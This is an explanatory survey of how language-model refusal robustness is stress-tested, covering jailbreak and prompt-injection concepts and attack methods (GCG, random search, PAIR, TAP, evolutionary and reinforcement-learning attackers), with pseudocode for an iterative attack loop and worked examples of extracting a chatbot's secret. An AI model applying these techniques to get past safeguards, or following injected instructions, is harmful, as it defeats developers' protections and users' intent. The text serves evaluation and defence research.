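# Fixed-template, template-adaptive and live adversarial attacks in testing language-model safety

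## What a refusal stress test is and how the three attack methods differ

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon or running a fraud. A model that refuses a plain request may still answer if the user disguises it, sets it inside a story or asks again. A refusal stress test measures how often that happens. Testers collect harmful requests that the model ought to refuse, try to get each one answered by some indirect route, and count how many attempts succeed. They want to know the model's refusal robustness, meaning how reliably it keeps refusing despite these tactics.

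Some testers write all their prompts in advance. Others use an algorithm that revises a prompt based on the model's response, or have a person or a second language model choose each move during the attack. The choice of method can greatly change the result. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of those defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, based on tests with stored prompts or weak automated attacks.

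### The parts of a test

A test starts from a base request, or goal, which is the plain harmful request that the attacker wants answered. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write it as P in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The attack is a transformation τ (tau) that turns P into a new prompt τ(P), for example by adding a string of characters to the end or by encoding the request. A template is a τ that anyone can reuse because it accepts any base request. In the simplest case, τ leaves P unchanged, which gives testers a baseline for how often the model answers undisguised requests.

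The prompt goes to the target, L. That means the model together with whatever surrounds it in the test: its filters, its system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's text) and settings such as temperature, which governs how much chance enters into the choice of words. Two tests of the same model under different system prompts are, strictly, tests of different targets. The target returns a reply, L(τ(P)), and a judge J, who may be a person, a simple rule or another model, marks it 1 for a successful attack or 0 for a failure. An attempt succeeds when

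J(L(τ(P)); P) = 1.

P appears twice in that formula because the judge has to compare the reply with the original request. Disguising a request can make it unrecognisable. Kim, Na and Choi (2025), in *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts*, had a language model work 22 harmful requests into 20 templates, then asked a model to pick from the list of 22 the request that each prompt contained. It picked correctly about 87% of the time. In the remaining cases the model failed to identify the original request, and a helpful answer to such a prompt would be weak evidence about refusals.

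The attack success rate (ASR) adds up the judge's marks. With n base requests and one attempt at each, it is

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ),

the share of base requests that got an answer. Other studies report the share of all attempts, or the share of base requests for which at least one of K attempts succeeded, and these figures can lie far apart. The judge also makes mistakes, so the rate is an estimate even when the arithmetic is right.

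The formula is based on a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can see, and what resources the attacker can use. Chouldechova and colleagues define it as a triple: the true criterion of success, which the judge only approximates; the population of harmful requests from which the test set is sampled; and the conditions under which the attacker works. These conditions include the query budget, which is the number of times the attacker may query the target for one base request.

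### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a target to answer a request it is meant to refuse. Suppose a publisher instructs its chatbot to keep the ending of a new novel secret, but a reader gets the chatbot to reveal it by asking for a quiz on the book with an answer key. The reader is the attacker, and the quiz request is the jailbreak.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page of restaurant reviews, where one restaurant's owner has hidden a line telling any AI system to recommend his restaurant above the others. The assistant follows the line as an instruction, so the summary favours his restaurant, and the user may never notice.

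People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which led Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, to publish a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Even writers who distinguish the two draw the line in different places. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* defines injection as overriding the developer's original instructions, and by that definition the reader of the novel has performed an injection. The definitions here follow Nasr and colleagues, for whom a jailbreak defeats the designer's intent and an injection defeats the user's.

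Many of the best comparisons of attack methods concern prompt injection, and the success rates they report do not measure refusal robustness. An injected instruction may be to do something ordinary, such as send an email or delete a file, so a model could be very good at recognising harmful requests and still follow it.

### What the attacker may change after a reply

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. In *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) draw a red-teaming system as a chain from attack to response to evaluation, with an optional arrow from the evaluation back to the next attack. The three attack methods can be sorted by what the attacker may change after a reply comes back.

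In a fixed-template attack, the testers settle every prompt before the target answers any of them. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "static" for attackers who produce their whole plan at the outset, even if it runs to several turns. The fourth message goes out as written even if the target refused the second or had already provided everything the attacker wanted by the third. In the paper's notation, a static attacker's prompts depend only on the base request, while an interactive attacker's next prompt also depends on the earlier prompts, the replies and, optionally, scores for those replies.

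A template-adaptive attack changes the prompt from one attempt to the next, using an algorithm that stays the same whatever the target replies. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of characters to attach to the request, using calculations on the target's internal parameters to choose which characters to swap. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt based on the last failed attempt.

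A live adversary may change the whole strategy. After a refusal, a person can drop the subject, return to it from another angle, or spend several turns on harmless topics first. Much of this happens within one conversation, where the target's earlier replies become part of its input and the attacker can use them.

*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes a mental-health safety test in which a simulated user puts a chatbot under growing emotional pressure. In one mode, the simulated user follows a preset path of escalation regardless of the chatbot's replies, which makes it a fixed attack. In the other, a planning model looks at each reply and directs the next message at whatever weakness has just appeared, which makes it a live attack. The character and subject are the same in both modes, so the difference between the two methods is easy to see.

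PAIR is hard to classify. It seems like a live attack because its attacker is a language model that reads replies and can move from one style of disguise to a very different one. Purpura and colleagues treat PAIR and the related TAP as "iterative" attacks, which adapt one seed prompt over repeated attempts, keeping track only of earlier versions of that seed, and do not build on a conversation with the target. The same reasoning puts them among the template-adaptive attacks. The algorithm fixes the attacker model's job in advance (rewrite this prompt, try again), and the target has no record of earlier attempts. This classification is partly a convention. Nasr and colleagues fit gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human testers into a single loop. They wanted to find out whether a defence breaks at all, so they did not need to distinguish between these methods.

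### What the attacker can see

An attacker's access to the model is separate from the attack method, though test reports sometimes confuse the two. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, can inspect its internal states and calculate how a small change in the prompt would alter the output. An attacker with output probabilities sees how likely the model was to produce each possible next word or word fragment, and so can tell a near miss from a flat refusal. An attacker with text-only access sees only the reply. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks in conversation, assumes text-only access and specifies that the attacker cannot see the model's parameters, output probabilities, safety classifiers or system prompt.

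Testers who can only exchange text with a model may still have different levels of access. The human testers in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) used an ordinary chat window, which doesn't let users edit the model's replies. Programmers who reach a model through its API, the interface meant for software, may be able to edit its earlier replies before sending the conversation back.

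An attacker's access to the target model limits which methods they can use but doesn't determine which one they choose. GCG needs the model's weights, PAIR needs only text, and someone who has the weights can still send a stored template. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which the attacker builds on the target itself, from transfer attacks, which the attacker builds on another model. With a transfer attack, an attacker can use an open model's weights to find a string and can then try it on a closed one.

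Attackers may also have access to scores, which is easy to overlook. *MT-JailBench* points out that the signal used to evaluate a reply can also steer the attacker's next turn. When Nasr and colleagues tested detectors of prompt injection, they fed each detector's confidence score back to their search algorithm, although someone using a finished product would not normally see that score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluation, recommends that reports of multi-turn tests state the maximum number of turns, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether the attacker observes hidden policy signals.

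### Borderline cases

In one-shot reframing, a model rewrites each base request once, without seeing any reply from the target. The "embedded" templates of Kim and colleagues are an example. A conventional template has a slot for the request, but here a language model spreads the request through the whole text, so the prompt reads as if someone had written it for the occasion. The wording is tailored to the request, but because the target's replies don't influence it, the test belongs with the fixed-template attacks.

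Resampling means sending the same prompt repeatedly. At any temperature above zero the replies vary, and a target that refused nine times may answer on the tenth. The attacker uses the replies only to decide when to stop, so resampling is also a fixed attack, with a larger query budget. Best-of-N, which makes a new random change to the prompt at each attempt, is a fixed attack too, because testers could generate all the altered prompts in advance.

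A template can be labelled either adaptive or fixed when testers tune it on one model and then reuse it unchanged. Andriushchenko and two colleagues published a well-known set of jailbreaks in 2024 as "simple adaptive attacks". *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), which tests whether models guard information behind a password, put its own requests into a template of that kind and listed it as a static jailbreak, with GCG and PAIR as the adaptive ones. Both labels are right, because the attack method depends on how the test was run, which can't be determined from the text of a prompt.

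In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) turned this into a way of making benchmarks. They ran existing attack algorithms against four small open models, kept the prompts that worked on the most models, and tested them unchanged on models that had not been used to build the set. The most effective set of single-message prompts had an average success rate of 81.8% across those new models. Although adaptive search produced the prompts, the new models faced a fixed-template test. Its advantage is that every model faces the same prompts, but it doesn't show how each model would have fared had the search been run against it.

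If the search used the target itself, the final run is still fixed, but the attack's total effort includes the queries used for tuning. The word "adaptive" is also ambiguous. Nasr and colleagues use it for an attacker who designs the attack to counter a particular defence, and *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) uses "defense-aware" for one who knows the system prompt or the filtering rules. Such an attacker could study a filter for a week, write a single prompt and send it once. Security researchers would call that attack adaptive, but it is a fixed-template attack by the sorting question because no reply from the target changed the prompt.

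The last case is recorded human conversations. The testers in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (August 2024) were live adversaries, but by October *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2024) described the published collection of their conversations as a static dataset. The collection is static when someone replays it against a new model, because the recorded human messages stay the same even if the new model refuses where the old one hesitated.

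When testers replay a conversation against a new model, they also have to decide how to fill the model's turns. They can send only the human turns and let the new model answer each one, but later messages may then refer to things it never wrote. Or they can supply the old model's replies as a finished history and ask only for the last answer, which requires more access than a chat window gives. Zhang and colleagues supplied the old replies with their multi-turn prompts, and checked whether the attack worked better on the model that had written them. They saw no notable difference for the one attack they examined, which they transferred among their four small models. This result is somewhat reassuring about reusing replies, but it doesn't show what the human tester would have tried next.

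Developers use both replayed and fresh attacks. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI reports regression tests against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods and, separately, new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attackers. A companion overview from OpenAI compares Astra with its predecessor on difficult requests drawn from real use and from adversarial human red-teaming. If OpenAI sent those requests as recorded, they were a fixed set for Astra, even though people originally wrote them live.

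## Fixed-template attacks

In the simplest refusal stress test, testers write all the prompts before contacting the target model, by inserting each harmful request into each template. They send every prompt once, and a judge marks the replies. Kim and colleagues' 20 templates and 22 requests produce 440 prompts.

### Building the grid

Kim and colleagues took their requests from CategoricalHarmfulQA, a published collection that covers 11 categories of harm, and picked two from each. Choosing by category keeps one kind of harm from dominating the results, as easily happens with an unbalanced set. Before comparing 17 attacks on nine models in *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined AdvBench, an older set, and found that 24 of its 500 requests were about bombs. A random sample of 100 requests covered only 11 of the 17 categories of misuse they had compiled from five companies'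 policies. Their own set has 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories. They dropped the seventeenth category, child endangerment, which is one of the gravest harms, after OpenAI warned them that it prohibits submitting such material for any purpose.

Kim and colleagues took their 20 templates from Reddit posts and two research collections, WildJailbreak and S-Eval. They left out templates that were very long, very short or awkward to combine with the requests. These exclusions were reasonable, but they mean the set is hand-picked rather than a random sample of the jailbreaks in circulation.

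Some fixed tests give each request its own jailbreak instead of crossing requests with templates. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a set of 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, each with one role-play or scenario jailbreak. The prompts came from earlier PAIR attacks, and some failed even against models with no added defence. Such prompts can't test a defence, because they would fail whether or not it worked. The researchers therefore had an attacker model write new jailbreaks until they had a successful one for more than 90% of the requests they used in training, and then froze the set.

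This check can admit a prompt that succeeded once, which may then fail on a second run by chance. Testers should run the finished set on the undefended model again before comparing it with the defended one. Otherwise, they will attribute some of these chance failures to the defence.

Chance also affects the target's replies. For nearly all their attacks, Chu and colleagues generated only the most likely reply to each prompt. This makes the results easier to repeat, but it leaves out less likely replies that a user would sometimes get at normal settings.

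### Where the request goes

Kim and colleagues distinguish three types of template. A fixed-slot template is a block of text with one gap, and the request goes into the gap unchanged. Anyone who has the templates and requests can rebuild the test exactly, and because each request appears word for word, there is no need to check whether its meaning has changed. However, the 22 prompts from one template may differ by only a sentence in a long text, so a test with few templates covers only a narrow range of attacks.

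With a model-generated template, a language model writes the whole prompt and can change the setting, tone and phrasing each time. The prompts are much more varied and probably closer to what real users write, but the request can get softened or lost. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort 1,500 WildJailbreak prompts by type of harm. Adult content and child exploitation rarely appeared, while illicit trade and cybercrime were more common. Three batches of 500 gave nearly the same distribution, so chance in sampling did not cause the imbalance, although biases in GPT-4o's labelling could have contributed. An average success rate over such a collection mostly reflects its most common categories.

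An embedded template is a compromise between the two, because the language model spreads the request through an existing template but keeps that template's structure. To measure variety, Kim and colleagues converted each prompt into a list of 768 numbers representing its content, then calculated how widely the prompts from each template spread out. The embedded prompts had more than five times the variance of the fixed-slot ones. Some increase was inevitable, because more of the text changes with the request. More varied wording also doesn't prove that the prompts find different weaknesses. The rewriting makes the prompts' intent somewhat less clear, as the 87% recognition rate showed.

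Using a model to write the prompts also causes practical problems. GPT-4o at first refused to write 119 of the 440 embedded prompts, and Kim and colleagues needed four rounds of added instructions to eliminate the refusals. Testers who drop the refused prompts will have gaps in their grid, probably for the most serious requests. A tester who repeats the process with a different model will get 440 different prompts. For embedded and model-generated templates, a reproducible test therefore requires the finished prompts as well as the procedure for generating them, and Kim and colleagues published theirs.

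The evidence that embedded templates also make stronger attacks is weak. Replies to them averaged 2.40 on a scale from 1 (full refusal) to 4 (full compliance), against 2.29 for WildJailbreak. Kim and colleagues call this average an attack success rate, although it doesn't measure the share of attacks that succeeded. WildJailbreak produced more replies at level 4, so counting only full compliance as success would have ranked it higher. Kim and colleagues attribute this to vague requests in WildJailbreak, which is plausible, since a model can fully comply with a vague request without doing much harm. But GPT-4o wrote the embedded prompts, answered them and graded the answers, so the ranking might not hold with other models in those roles.

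### What a fixed set does well

The main advantage of a fixed set is that every model is tested on the same prompts. The table below gives results from Chu and colleagues for three fixed-slot templates that were popular on a jailbreak-sharing site. Each figure is the percentage of the 160 requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Template | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
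|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 99 | 100 | 62 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 91 | 73 | 56 | 8 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 89 | 53 | 52 | 51 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

These models are old, but the table illustrates the method well. Because the templates are fixed, the attacker's skill and effort don't vary between models, so the differences along each row come from the models, apart from errors by the judge.

Fixed sets also take little time to prepare. Chu and colleagues count the preparation time for a ready-made template as zero, whereas PAIR took about 700 minutes on average to work through the 160 requests. This makes fixed sets well suited to regression tests, in which a developer reruns old attacks on each new version to check that earlier repairs still hold. OpenAI uses such tests for GPT-6 Astra. A good result is evidence that old weaknesses remain fixed, but it doesn't show whether there are new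 ones.

Testers can also break the results down by category of harm, because every category goes through the same attacks. In Chu and colleagues' study, attacks succeeded on 37% of requests for terrorist content and 70% of requests for political campaigning, averaged over all models and attacks, including adaptive ones. However, models often answered the political requests without any jailbreak. The ranking of attacks within a category can also differ from the overall ranking. On Llama 3.1, the attack with the best average in the study did worse on terrorist content than translation into a language that is rare in training data. Chu and colleagues suggest that the stronger attack left sensitive English phrases in the prompt, which the model's safeguards could detect.

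These breakdowns use few requests per category, however. With ten requests per category, the result of one request changes the success rate for a given attack and model by ten percentage points. Kim and colleagues' grid has 40 prompts per category but only two requests, so any finding about "cybercrime" from that grid is based on two requests.

### How much 440 prompts can tell

In a grid of 440 prompts built from 20 templates, the 22 prompts from each template share most of their text. If the target has learned to refuse that text, all 22 will probably fail, and if it hasn't, many of them will succeed. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with a correlation, ρ (rho). At ρ = 0, the result of one prompt doesn't help predict the results of others from the same template. At ρ = 1, each template works either on every request or on none, so the 440 prompts provide only as much evidence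 as 20 independent ones.

Suppose that ρ is 0.3. The standard correction from survey statistics is the design effect, D, which is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. With m prompts per template,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 21 × 0.3 = 7.3.

Dividing 440 by 7.3 gives about 60, so the 440 prompts carry as much information as about 60 independent ones. If 10% of the attempts succeed, the standard error without the correction is

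√(0.1 × 0.9 / 440) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. With 60 in place of 440, it is 3.9 points. The usual 95% interval, which runs about two standard errors either way, widens from roughly 7–13% to roughly 2–18%.

The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but a plausible one. On GPT-4, the three templates in the table above succeeded on 62%, 8% and 51% of the same requests, and a standard analysis-of-variance estimate of ρ from those figures is also about 0.3. Three templates are too few to establish the value, and the correlation will differ from model to model. It can't be estimated for Llama 3.1, because all three templates failed every time.

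Adding requests hardly helps, because with 20 templates and a ρ of 0.3, the effective number of prompts cannot exceed 20/0.3, or about 67. Spreading the same 440 prompts over 40 templates, with 11 requests each, raises the effective number to 110.

The calculation leaves out that prompts also cluster by request. Each request appears in 20 prompts, and some requests are easier to get answered than others, so the true uncertainty is larger. It also leaves out the precision testers can gain by giving two models the same grid and comparing them cell by cell. If a template is equally strong against both models, its effect cancels when testers subtract one success rate from the other, so the difference can be more precise than either rate alone.

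The correction matters for conclusions about templates outside the grid. A developer running a regression test may only want to know whether these particular attacks still work, which does not require estimating anything about a wider population of templates.

### Training on public templates

Once a template is public, developers can train their models to refuse it. The zeros for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 in the table above overstate how robust these models are. PAIR succeeded on 46% and 41% of the same requests, and both models answered 39% of the requests when Chu and colleagues made them without a template. The templates evidently made these models more likely to refuse. Chu and colleagues think the models' safeguards react to the jailbreak text, whatever request it contains.

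Filters can also stop fixed templates while letting adaptive attacks through. Chu and colleagues also ran their attacks on each model behind Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta that screens incoming prompts. The average success rates of the three public templates fell to zero, but that of TAP, which writes new prompts for each request, fell only from 65% to 59%. A tester who used only the public templates would have concluded that the filter protected the models from attack.

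Training on a wider range of templates doesn't necessarily fix this. Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRAN*, trained one small open model against attacks from four templates. Attacks then succeeded 6–10% of the time with those templates and 86–92% of the time with four that the model had not seen. A score on familiar templates can therefore be a very poor guide to how a model handles new ones. The study tested only one family of attacks on this one model, so the gap may differ in larger models with broader safety training.

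A developer can check for this by holding some templates back from training and comparing the two groups, as Liang and colleagues did. Outside testers have a harder time because they seldom know what a developer trained on. They can write new templates and keep them private, but then other researchers can't inspect the prompts or repeat the test, and this openness was part of the appeal of a fixed set. Private templates also stop being useful if the developer can collect them from its logs, which may be possible when the test runs through its service.

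The held-back templates need to differ in kind as well as in wording. The frozen set in *On-Policy Consistency Training* contains only role-play and scenario jailbreaks, with no ciphers or added strings of characters. It therefore tests one style of attack consistently, but a defence could do well on it while remaining vulnerable to other styles.

### How templates age

From 19 January to 30 August 2024, Chu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks with 12 of the same attacks, none of which needs access to a model's internals. On 16 February, the name "GPT-3.5" began to refer to a newer version of the model, and every attack except PAIR became less successful. The ready-made templates and most of the disguises based on encoding or translation largely stopped working. PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz, which mutates existing templates, remained comparatively effective. GPT-4 stayed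 on one named version throughout, and its results changed little, apart from minor declines for one ready-made template and one encoding.

In this study, the templates became less effective mostly in one step, when OpenAI replaced the model in February. One replacement in one product is weak evidence for a general rule. The study also doesn't show whether the drop came from training on these particular templates or from a general improvement in refusals, and both models are now long out of date. Test reports still need to state the exact model version and the date of the test. Even after the switch, the results for GPT-3.5 fluctuated slightly, and Chu and colleagues suspect that unannounced updates by OpenAI were the cause.

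Some templates still work unchanged on newer models. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and other terrorism. According to *Security Stress Test*, the model blocked every direct request, but low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98–100% of the time in every area. One public jailbreak from the time of the model's predecessor worked without modification.

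Old templates are therefore still worth running, because a success reveals a real weakness that anyone who can search the web can exploit. A failure is less informative, since the target may be robust or its developer may have seen that template before.

### Public benchmarks and government evaluations

Version 0.5 of the Jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes benchmarks for AI systems, compares a system's safety scores with and without jailbreaks. MLCommons first grades the system's responses to plain requests on an ordinary safety benchmark, using AILuminate v1.0 for text models and a separate suite for models that also take images. It then applies public, widely known jailbreaks and, by its own account, grades the responses with the same rubric. MLCommons calls the difference between the two scores the Resilience Gap, and reports it overall and for each type of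 hazard.

MLCommons tested 39 models and found none whose jailbreak score equalled its safety rating. Its page of text-only results, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, lists no systems with the top grade of Excellent and three with Very Good, which means somewhat better than a reference system. The page doesn't name the systems, so buyers can't use the results to choose between products.

The Resilience Gap needs to be reported alongside the two scores used to calculate it, because a system that gives harmful answers to 40% of requests, whether or not they are disguised, has a gap of zero. Developers could also narrow the gap by training on the attacks, which are public, but this might not improve resistance to new ones. The finding about the 39 models is harder to dismiss, because the attacks still lowered the scores even though developers could have prepared for them.

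Governments use known jailbreaks to compare models from different countries. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a common jailbreaking technique got R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, to answer 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American reference models answered 8%.

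TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* describes the attacks as public jailbreak prompts and mentions phishing and malware among the requests. Its figures, 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models, don't quite match NIST's 94%. TechRepublic writes that CAISI ran the models from their weights rather than through the companies' own services. That can't be true of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights are not public. If it is true of DeepSeek, CAISI tested the model without any filters that the company adds to its own service, while the closed American models may have had theirs in place.

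Even so, a difference of 86 points is too large to put down to a few unusual requests. The inference about the American models is weaker. As in the clustering example, a single technique is a single cluster, however many requests the testers put through it. The 8% may mean that American developers had already dealt with this technique, and it is a poor guide to how their models would respond to another. For prompt injection, NIST also reports that agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

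CAISI was more cautious in its later assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It found the model potentially more robust against jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, although GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American reference models' did. CAISI added that it had tested only jailbreaks delivered through the prompt. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards by other means, even if the model resists those jailbreaks.

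## Attacks that revise a template in response to the target

When the target refuses a prompt, a template-adaptive attack searches for a small change of wording that would get an answer. A test with a fixed set of prompts goes to the next prompt after a refusal, even if such a change would have worked.

### The four-step loop

Nasr and colleagues call the steps of their common loop Propose, Score, Select and Update. In outline:

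```
pool ← starting prompts
while queries remain in the budget:
    candidates ← PROPOSE new prompts from the pool
    for each candidate:
        reply ← target's answer to the candidate
        SCORE the reply against the base request
        if the reply counts as a success: stop and return the candidate
    pool ← SELECT the most promising candidates
    UPDATE the proposer with the replies and scores
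return "no success found"
```

Suppose the publisher has since trained its chatbot, which has to keep the ending of a novel secret, to refuse quizzes. The attacker proposes three requests: a quiz, a review of the last chapter and a list of the characters. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 10 by how much of the ending it reveals. The chatbot refuses the quiz, and its list of characters reveals nothing, so both replies score 1. Its review mentions a funeral and scores 5. The algorithm selects the review request and records in the attacker's notes that reviews reveal some of the plot. In the second round, the attacker proposes three variations on the review request, and one of the replies names the character who died. The judge marks a success and the loop stops.

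Each request starts a new conversation, so the chatbot's input contains no sign that anyone is getting closer to the secret. The methods in the table carry out the four steps differently.

| Method | What changes between attempts | Feedback the search needs |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | A string added to the request | Calculations on the target's weights |
| Random search | A string added to a hand-written template | Probabilities of the target's next words |
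| PAIR | The whole prompt | The reply and a judge's mark |
| TAP | Several versions of the prompt at once | Replies, marks and a check that each prompt is on topic |
| Evolutionary search | A varied pool of prompts | Replies and graded scores |
| Reinforcement learning | The attacker model's own weights | A numerical score for each attempt |

GCG uses the most queries of these attacks, about 256,000 for each base request in its usual form. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient methods unreliable for language models. A tiny change to a pixel has a small, predictable effect, but text changes a whole word or word fragment at a time, and one substitution can change the reply greatly and unpredictably. They generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

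### Random search on part of a template

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2025, first released in 2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion showed that a very simple search can be an effective attack. They wrote a template by hand, put each of 50 harmful requests into it and added a string of characters at the end. The search algorithm changes a small part of the string at random and keeps the change if it makes the target more likely to begin its reply with a word of agreement. Otherwise, it tries another change. The method uses no gradients and no second language model.

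The attack does need the target's output probabilities, because they can show which of two refused prompts came closer to working. If the chance of a compliant opening was one in a million for the first prompt and one in ten thousand for the second, the second is the better one to keep revising.

The template alone succeeded on none of the 50 requests against Llama-2-Chat-7B, a small Meta model known at the time for resisting jailbreaks. Adding random search raised the success rate to about half. Starting the search on difficult requests with a string that had already worked on an easier one raised it to 100%. The last two tests used the same target, template and algorithm, so the whole difference between them came from the choice of starting string.

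Random search of this kind stops working when a developer withholds the probabilities. Anthropic's Claude models did not reveal them, so Andriushchenko and colleagues had to attack those models in other ways. Two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models relied on an API setting that affected the reported probabilities, and they became ineffective after OpenAI changed how that setting worked. Such changes make an attack harder to build by removing a source of feedback, but they do not make the model refuse more often, so a prompt found by other means would work as well as before.

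### Rewriting by an attacker model

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, in which a second language model writes the attack prompts. This attacker model starts with the base request and general instructions. After a failure, the prompt, the target's answer and the judge's score go into the attacker's history. The attacker then writes a short assessment of what to improve, followed by a new prompt.

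For each base request, PAIR runs 30 separate streams of at most three attempts each, so it may query the target up to 90 times, but no stream revises its first prompt more than twice. Chao and colleagues found that many short streams generally worked well. This design makes it hard to say how much of PAIR's success comes from adapting to the target's replies, because 30 separate starts would produce some successes even if the attacker ignored every reply.

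In tests with 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2, and none against Claude 2. Its successful attacks on Vicuna took ten queries on average.

### Searching a tree of prompts

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). At each level, the attacker model writes several variations of each remaining prompt. An evaluator model removes variations whose request no longer matches the base request. The rest go to the target, the evaluator scores the replies, and only the highest-scoring prompts move on to the next level. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, a search that keeps a limited number of the best candidates at each step. PAIR is the special case with one variation per prompt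 and no pruning.

Mehrotra and colleagues removed one part of TAP at a time to see what each contributed. They tested with 50 requests against GPT-4 Turbo, which was one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time.

| Version | Requests answered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without off-topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

The version without branching did badly even though the researchers repeated it 40 times per request and counted a single success as enough. Branching evidently helped because the search could drop a poor line of attack and put its remaining queries into a better one. Leaving out the pruning also lowered the success rate, even though the search then discarded fewer prompts before trying them. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that this is because the pool has limited room, so enough off-topic prompts can push out all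 the useful ones.

PAIR succeeded on 44% of the same requests, 40 percentage points less than TAP. However, GPT-4 both guided the searches and judged their results, so part of TAP's lead could have come from prompts that suited GPT-4 as a judge. The researchers also labelled the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. By those labels, TAP succeeded on 76% and PAIR on 58%, a lead of 18 points.

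### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search creates new prompts by altering earlier ones that did well. Nasr and colleagues built one with three components and used it mainly on prompt injection. The controller stores past attempts and picks which ones to develop. The mutator, a language model, receives those attempts with their results and writes new versions. The scorer runs each new version against the target and returns the target's output and a critic model's score from 1 to 10.

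The controller's main difficulty is keeping the pool varied. If it kept only the top scorers, the pool could soon consist of near-copies of one idea, leaving no alternatives if that idea failed. Nasr and colleagues therefore kept several separate populations and sorted prompts into a grid by length and diversity, keeping only the best prompt in each cell. A long prompt with a middling score can survive because it doesn't compete with short ones. The grid did better than a simpler, single-pool algorithm in a few settings, but they doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm has much effect.

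The search could use up to 800 queries for each scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. It tried encodings, other languages, unusual file formats and text disguised as system messages, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. Its advantage was that it could try many known ideas on a particular target and keep adjusting whichever began to work.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar search to whole attack methods. It keeps a library of attacks and records how often each attack or combination of attacks has succeeded and the resources it used. A language model uses this record to choose an attack for the next request, so the system can carry over what it learned from earlier requests, whereas PAIR begins each base request with an empty history. A second agent searches recent research papers for new attacks, writes code for the promising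 ones and adds those that pass a trial to the library. The tester therefore doesn't have to decide in advance which methods will be available to the attacker.

### Training the attacker

In all the methods so far, the attacker model stays the same and only the text it receives changes. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights so that it is more likely to write prompts like those that succeeded.

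Nasr and colleagues let their attacker make five attempts in each session, seeing the target's output and a score after every attempt. The best of the five scores counted as the result of the session. They ran 32 sessions for each test case, then adjusted the attacker's weights according to how the sessions compared. The usual form of this comparison gives attempt i an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

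where rᵢ is its score, r̄ is the average score of the group and s is the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

An attacker's progress can be very uneven. Against Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector, the attacker at first produced only simple prompts, which all scored low. Partway through training it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into an attack that targeted specific details of the detector. Against other defences, its scores rose gradually.

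The attacker can also learn while working on a single request. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) updates a small set of added weights after each group of attempts at a harmful request and resets them before the next request. This raised average success within 120 attempts to 72.4%, from 55.9% for an unchanged attacker that kept sampling.

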